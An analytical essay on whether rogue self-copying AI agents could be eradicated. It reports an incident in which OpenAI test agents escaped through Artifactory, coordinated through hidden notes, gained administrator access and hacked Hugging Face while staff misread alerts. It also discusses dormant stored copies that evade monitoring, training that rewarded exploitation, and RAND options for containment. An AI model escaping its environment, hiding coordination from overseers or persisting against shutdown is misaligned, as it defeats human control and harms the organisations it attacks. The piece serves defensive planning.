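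An agent that carries its own weights has no central off switch. It can run on any suitable machine, so defenders have to deal with each machine or hosting provider separately.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What may remain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Scripts, accounts and stolen credentials |
| Rented servers | The hosting company, once it knows which customer to cut off | Copies rented from other companies, stored files |
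| Hacked machines | Each machine's owner, or police with authority in that country | Copies on every machine not yet cleaned |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes how even agents that companies deploy on purpose can be beyond any one organisation's control. One organisation may govern every agent in a system and be able to stop them all. Several organisations may share a system under agreed rules, so that none of them can act on the whole system alone. On the open internet, there may be no central authority at all. An agent that nobody admits to running is even harder to stop.

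The July attack crossed these boundaries even though the models stayed at OpenAI. The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service, and used it to attack Hugging Face. They also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI had to arrange for those files to be removed, and it had to compare evidence with Hugging Face before it understood what had happened.

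Defenders would need authority to delete a self-copying agent from every infected machine. In the Palisade trials, a chain of three copies passed through four countries in under three hours. The American warrants for deleting the PlugX malware covered only computers in the United States, and getting similar authority in four countries would probably take much longer than the agent took to spread through them.

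### How long the agents went unnoticed

The agents began misusing Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. They left notes for one another in Artifactory and later used flaws in it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw agents exchanging notes and going online without permission |
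| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | An alert led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion and took that installation offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
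| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face |

OpenAI made that connection 55 days after the agents first got onto the internet in May, and 12 days after they got back onto it. If they had been copying themselves at the average rate in Guan and colleagues' experiment, one copy would have become about 190 in those 12 days.

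OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts, but staff misjudged what they meant. In June they traced the suspicious activity to the correct test and let it continue. In early July the leaders of incident response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the threat was contained and somebody had alerted the FBI. Hugging Face had found the intruder first, without knowing whose it was.

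According to CyberInsider, OpenAI staff must now halt a test after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company also tested its current system for monitoring a model's written reasoning, and found that it would probably have caught the dangerous activity more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring would help with agents on OpenAI's servers. If an agent were running on its own weights on somebody else's machine, OpenAI couldn't read its reasoning, and the machine's owner would have to notice the traffic or the processor load.

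Other agents may be harder to notice than these were. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attacker, and the agents had already knocked Artifactory offline by using it so heavily. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) describes 544 files and other objects that the agents left in two public repositories. Investigators retrieved 510 of them. But the agents uploaded these objects in less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so the objects cover only a small part of what the agents did.

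### Copies that show no activity

Monitoring can find an agent only when it does something. A stored copy uses no processor time and sends no messages, so it can survive any search that looks for suspicious behaviour.

This limits how confident defenders can become. Suppose that after a clean-up there is a 50% chance that no copy remains, a 25% chance that at least one running copy remains, and a 25% chance that only stored copies remain. Defenders then monitor the network with a system that would detect a running copy 95% of the time, and they find nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that every copy has gone is

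0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25) ≈ 0.66.

Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 0.67. Watching for another ten years would not help if the stored copies could stay inactive that long. Defenders would have to get access to disks, backups and unplugged drives all over the world and search them.

Waiting would not eliminate stored copies of an agent as it eventually eliminates buried seed. Disks fail, but people back up their files and move them to new disks. If there were 1,000 stored copies, and 5% of them disappeared each year without anyone making more, it would take about 135 years for the expected number to fall below one. A 95% chance of deleting all 1,000 at once would require the chance of missing each copy to be no more than about one in 20,000.

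Some of these files would also be legal. If an agent runs on a public model, people all over the world may have the same weights on their computers for ordinary reasons. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company* describes Hugging Face's staff using GLM 5.2, a public Chinese model that they could run on their own servers, during their investigation. They turned to it because commercial AI tools refused to examine the attacker's hacking tools. A campaign to delete all public weights would have taken that model away from them.

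Eradication is defined only for wild populations, so it doesn't require removing pets. Lawful copies of the public weights are closer to pet cats than to feral ones, so defenders could count an agent as eradicated once they had removed its running copies and every stored copy of the software and instructions that made it spread. But anyone with the public weights could build a similar agent, just as pet cats can start a new feral population.

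Secret weights are easier to guard, as long as they have not left the company. OpenAI moved the saved versions of its experimental models into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. It did not say it had destroyed the saved versions, so a reservoir still exists under one company's control.

*Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an online essay, compares recovering the weights, if they did get out, to recalling a pirated film. Finding the listing that people used to download the film does not remove it from their computers. The essay concludes that even restarting every computer in the world from a clean disk would fail, because it would take days, hospitals have their own power supplies, and some people would refuse or would reload old files afterwards.

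The essay's alternative is to make it harder for an AI to obtain useful hardware. It estimates that about a million local networks had serious computing resources, and proposes central monitoring that could cut off machines on them. A rogue AI might then survive on other devices but would have fewer resources than the systems opposing it. A reader objected that this would not kill the AI, since it could find another way back. Pest managers would call the proposal continuing control.

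### Containment and neutralisation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on the difference between stopping an agent from acting and removing it. Containment cuts an AI system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat, and has to happen before anyone restores those services because otherwise the system may resume where it left off.

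His plan covers incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. If the cause is accidental, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, he recommends circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. They act automatically and are easy to reset. If an AI system is working against its operators, he recommends measures that officials escalate step by step and keep in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift them. The steps fall into three classes:

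- **Class 0** affects at most a single data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, and would probably harm billions of people.

An agent with stored copies could outlast any of these. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI system leaves copies of itself on other people's devices before containment, along with a program that watches for signs that the authorities are relaxing restrictions and then restarts the agent. The new copy might run very slowly, but it could use what it had learnt from the failed attempt.

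This case is hypothetical, and it requires planning and access that no AI system has demonstrated in the wild. But any stored copy that somebody might open later creates the same problem, even without a plan or a restart program. A drive infected with PlugX, for example, could sit in a drawer until its owner plugged it in.

Gruetzemacher thinks the one sure way to neutralise such a threat is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. Authorities could also replace the network and computing equipment, which he thinks would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was neutralised. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

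Pressure to lift restrictions would be strong, because their costs would rise every day while a dormant agent gave no sign of its presence. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until tests confirm that the threat is gone. This would restore some services while limiting what a copy could do if it restarted.

His framework leaves detection and verification for later work, even though its step-by-step measures are supposed to last until officials have verified success. He expects detection to be easier in many catastrophic incidents. That is reasonable while the AI system is doing visible harm, but much less so once containment has worked and only stored copies remain. Officials would then have to decide when to restore power or networks without a reliable way to check whether it was safe.

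### Cleaning up in the right order

As with Conficker, a surviving copy can reinfect a cleaned machine, so the order of the work matters. If staff change passwords while an agent still controls the computer, for example, it can read the new ones. A safer order is:

1. Disconnect the affected machines, so that copies can't move between them during the work.
2. Rebuild each machine from a clean source instead of deleting only the programs that staff have found.
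3. Fix the flaws that let the agent in.
4. Replace every password and key that the agent could have seen, using a machine that it never reached.
5. Reconnect the machines and keep watching them.

Rebuilding a machine, like spreading poison bait across an island, puts everything there at risk, so staff do not have to find each hidden program. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff stopped six groups of running programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. Those steps dealt only with what the staff had found, but they also began rebuilding the compromised cluster of computers, its database and its storage.

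Credentials can let an agent back in even if no copy of it remains on the machine. On 19 July, agents using a different experimental model found an encrypted signing key that the earlier attackers had left in Artifactory, along with what they needed to decrypt it. They used the key to make new administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted. The old key acted as a reservoir, although it isn't a copy of anything that reproduces.

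The first clean-up, in early July, failed for another reason. OpenAI afterwards started new agents from models with the same tendencies, so the problem could return even if no earlier agent survived. Staff had taken the compromised installation offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again. Those agents later used a flaw that nobody had known about.

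Training had probably strengthened those tendencies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or not working, and that some were rewarded after doing so. Every copy of a model starts with what it learned in training, so cleaning the machines and running the same model again risks another outbreak.

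### Survivors or a new release

Defenders who find an agent after a clean-up need to know whether it survived or arrived afterwards, just as conservationists do when they find mice on a cleared island. If it survived, defenders should search for the machine, file or key they missed. If somebody released it again, as probably happened with Emotet, they should look for that person and for any other means the person still has of spreading it.

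When rats reappear after an eradication, geneticists can often tell survivors from newcomers by their DNA, but copies of the same weights are identical wherever they come from. The software around the weights may be more useful, because an agent that rewrites its own programs as it spreads will accumulate changes. A later copy with the same changes, or with passwords stolen during the first outbreak, probably descends from that outbreak. Even then, it may not be a survivor, since a person could have saved a copy during the first outbreak and released it later.

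*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured very different, sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they believed China, terrorists or the AI itself was behind the attack. Many also thought current capabilities were inadequate. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively, because in the scenario it had already spread so far. They wanted a detailed plan in place before a crisis and faster ways to analyse an attack.

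### Three drastic options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines what the United States might do if such an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considers only measures that the country could in theory take quickly, alone and on a global scale, which excludes local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre. The table applies the conditions for eradication to his three options.

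| Condition | Electromagnetic pulse | Internet shutdown | AI that hunts the rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches every copy | no | no | only on machines it can enter |
| Removes copies faster than they spread | uncertain | slows spread but removes nothing | unknown |
| Keeps new copies out | no | partly, while it lasts | perhaps, while it keeps running |
| Helps find survivors | no | no | possibly |

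**An electromagnetic pulse** from a nuclear warhead detonated at high altitude causes sudden high voltages in wires, which can destroy electronic equipment. But a metal-sided building without windows weakens the field inside tenfold, and the construction of data centres may shield them well. The strongest effects would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per detonation. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, so covering all of it would take about 1,500.

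Even then, the AI might return from backups. The attack would miss many places where copies could survive, and it would destroy much of the power and communications equipment that people needed to find them. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks it may not be a viable option.

**Shutting down the internet** might stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

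- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **The address system.** Authorities could shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. Stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses anyway.
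- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links.

Vermeer says that such a shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. It might be most useful for dividing the internet into zones, as glaciers divided South Georgia, so that defenders could clear one zone without copies moving in from the next. Some copies would still get through, though, and clearing the zones would be harder than usual because the shutdown would block the fastest known way to clean large numbers of machines, which is to send them instructions over the internet. Police removed Emotet and PlugX this way, and software companies deliver most security updates over the internet too.

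**AI tools** come in two versions. The first, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread to as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. This could weaken running copies but wouldn't affect stored ones. Defenders would also have a second invasive program to remove, and Vermeer isn't sure it would be wise to give that program an off switch, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

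The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would enter infected machines and delete the rogue, and it is the only one of the two AI tools designed for eradication. It would need to be skilled enough to defeat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer fears that these requirements may conflict. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue might have only the hardware it could steal.

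Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. An AI tool built to hunt the rogue agent could attack running copies as fast as they spread, which people relying on warrants and warning letters could not do. It could not reach a copy on an unplugged drive, or a machine whose security flaws the rogue agent had patched after getting in. It would also break into other people's computers on a far larger scale than the PlugX operation, for which the FBI needed nine warrants.

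Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, thinks hunters would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because hunters can't quickly cut off an AI's power or network. But hunters need a network to travel on, so if authorities shut down the internet to contain the rogue AI, they also stop the hunters, unless they reconnect one zone at a time. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first and a shutdown afterwards, which avoids this conflict but gives the rogue AI longer to spread.

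He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should prepare coordinated responses in advance and put most of their effort into prevention. The conditions for eradication also support this conclusion, because all three tools act mainly on running copies and none offers a way to find stored ones.

### Whether copying is too difficult to sustain

All of this would matter less if self-copying agents could not survive for long outside a laboratory, as the computer security writer Chris Rohlf argued in *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024). An agent would need computing power, storage and money, or enough skill to take over other people's machines, and he thought no model at the time had that skill. He also pointed out that internet-wide worms had become rarer as companies patched faster, detection improved and internet software became more varied. He rated the likelihood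 of autonomous replication as "extremely low in the short to medium term".

Rohlf's argument about skill was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds. He expected agents to struggle with remote systems that they could not study closely, but OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and at Hugging Face they went from running code on one part of the system to controlling several clusters of computers in under 13 hours. He did identify escape from a test environment as the more immediate concern, and the July attack began that way. Variety in software also gives less protection against agents that can look for a different weakness on each machine, as they did in the experiments by Guan and colleagues.

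The argument about money was always weaker. Rohlf himself thought an agent could earn more than enough from ordinary online work to keep running. He didn't think it could earn enough to train new models, but it doesn't need to do that to copy itself. He put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would rent one A100 chip for 285 to 570 years at $1 to $2 an hour.

Other parts of his case still hold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used OpenAI's computers and ran on some of the most capable models in existence. A self-copying agent would have to use weights it could obtain and hardware it could rent or steal, and its operators or victims might cut it off at any time. Hugging Face contained the July attack within days, before OpenAI noticed it. The laboratory trials used targets with planted weaknesses, so they don't show that a population could sustain itself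 against defenders trying to remove it.

These difficulties apply to running copies. A stored copy doesn't need a graphics processor, earn money or break into computers, and storing a 119-gigabyte file costs very little. Rohlf's argument therefore gives some reason to expect that defenders could suppress an outbreak, but much less reason to expect that they could delete every copy.
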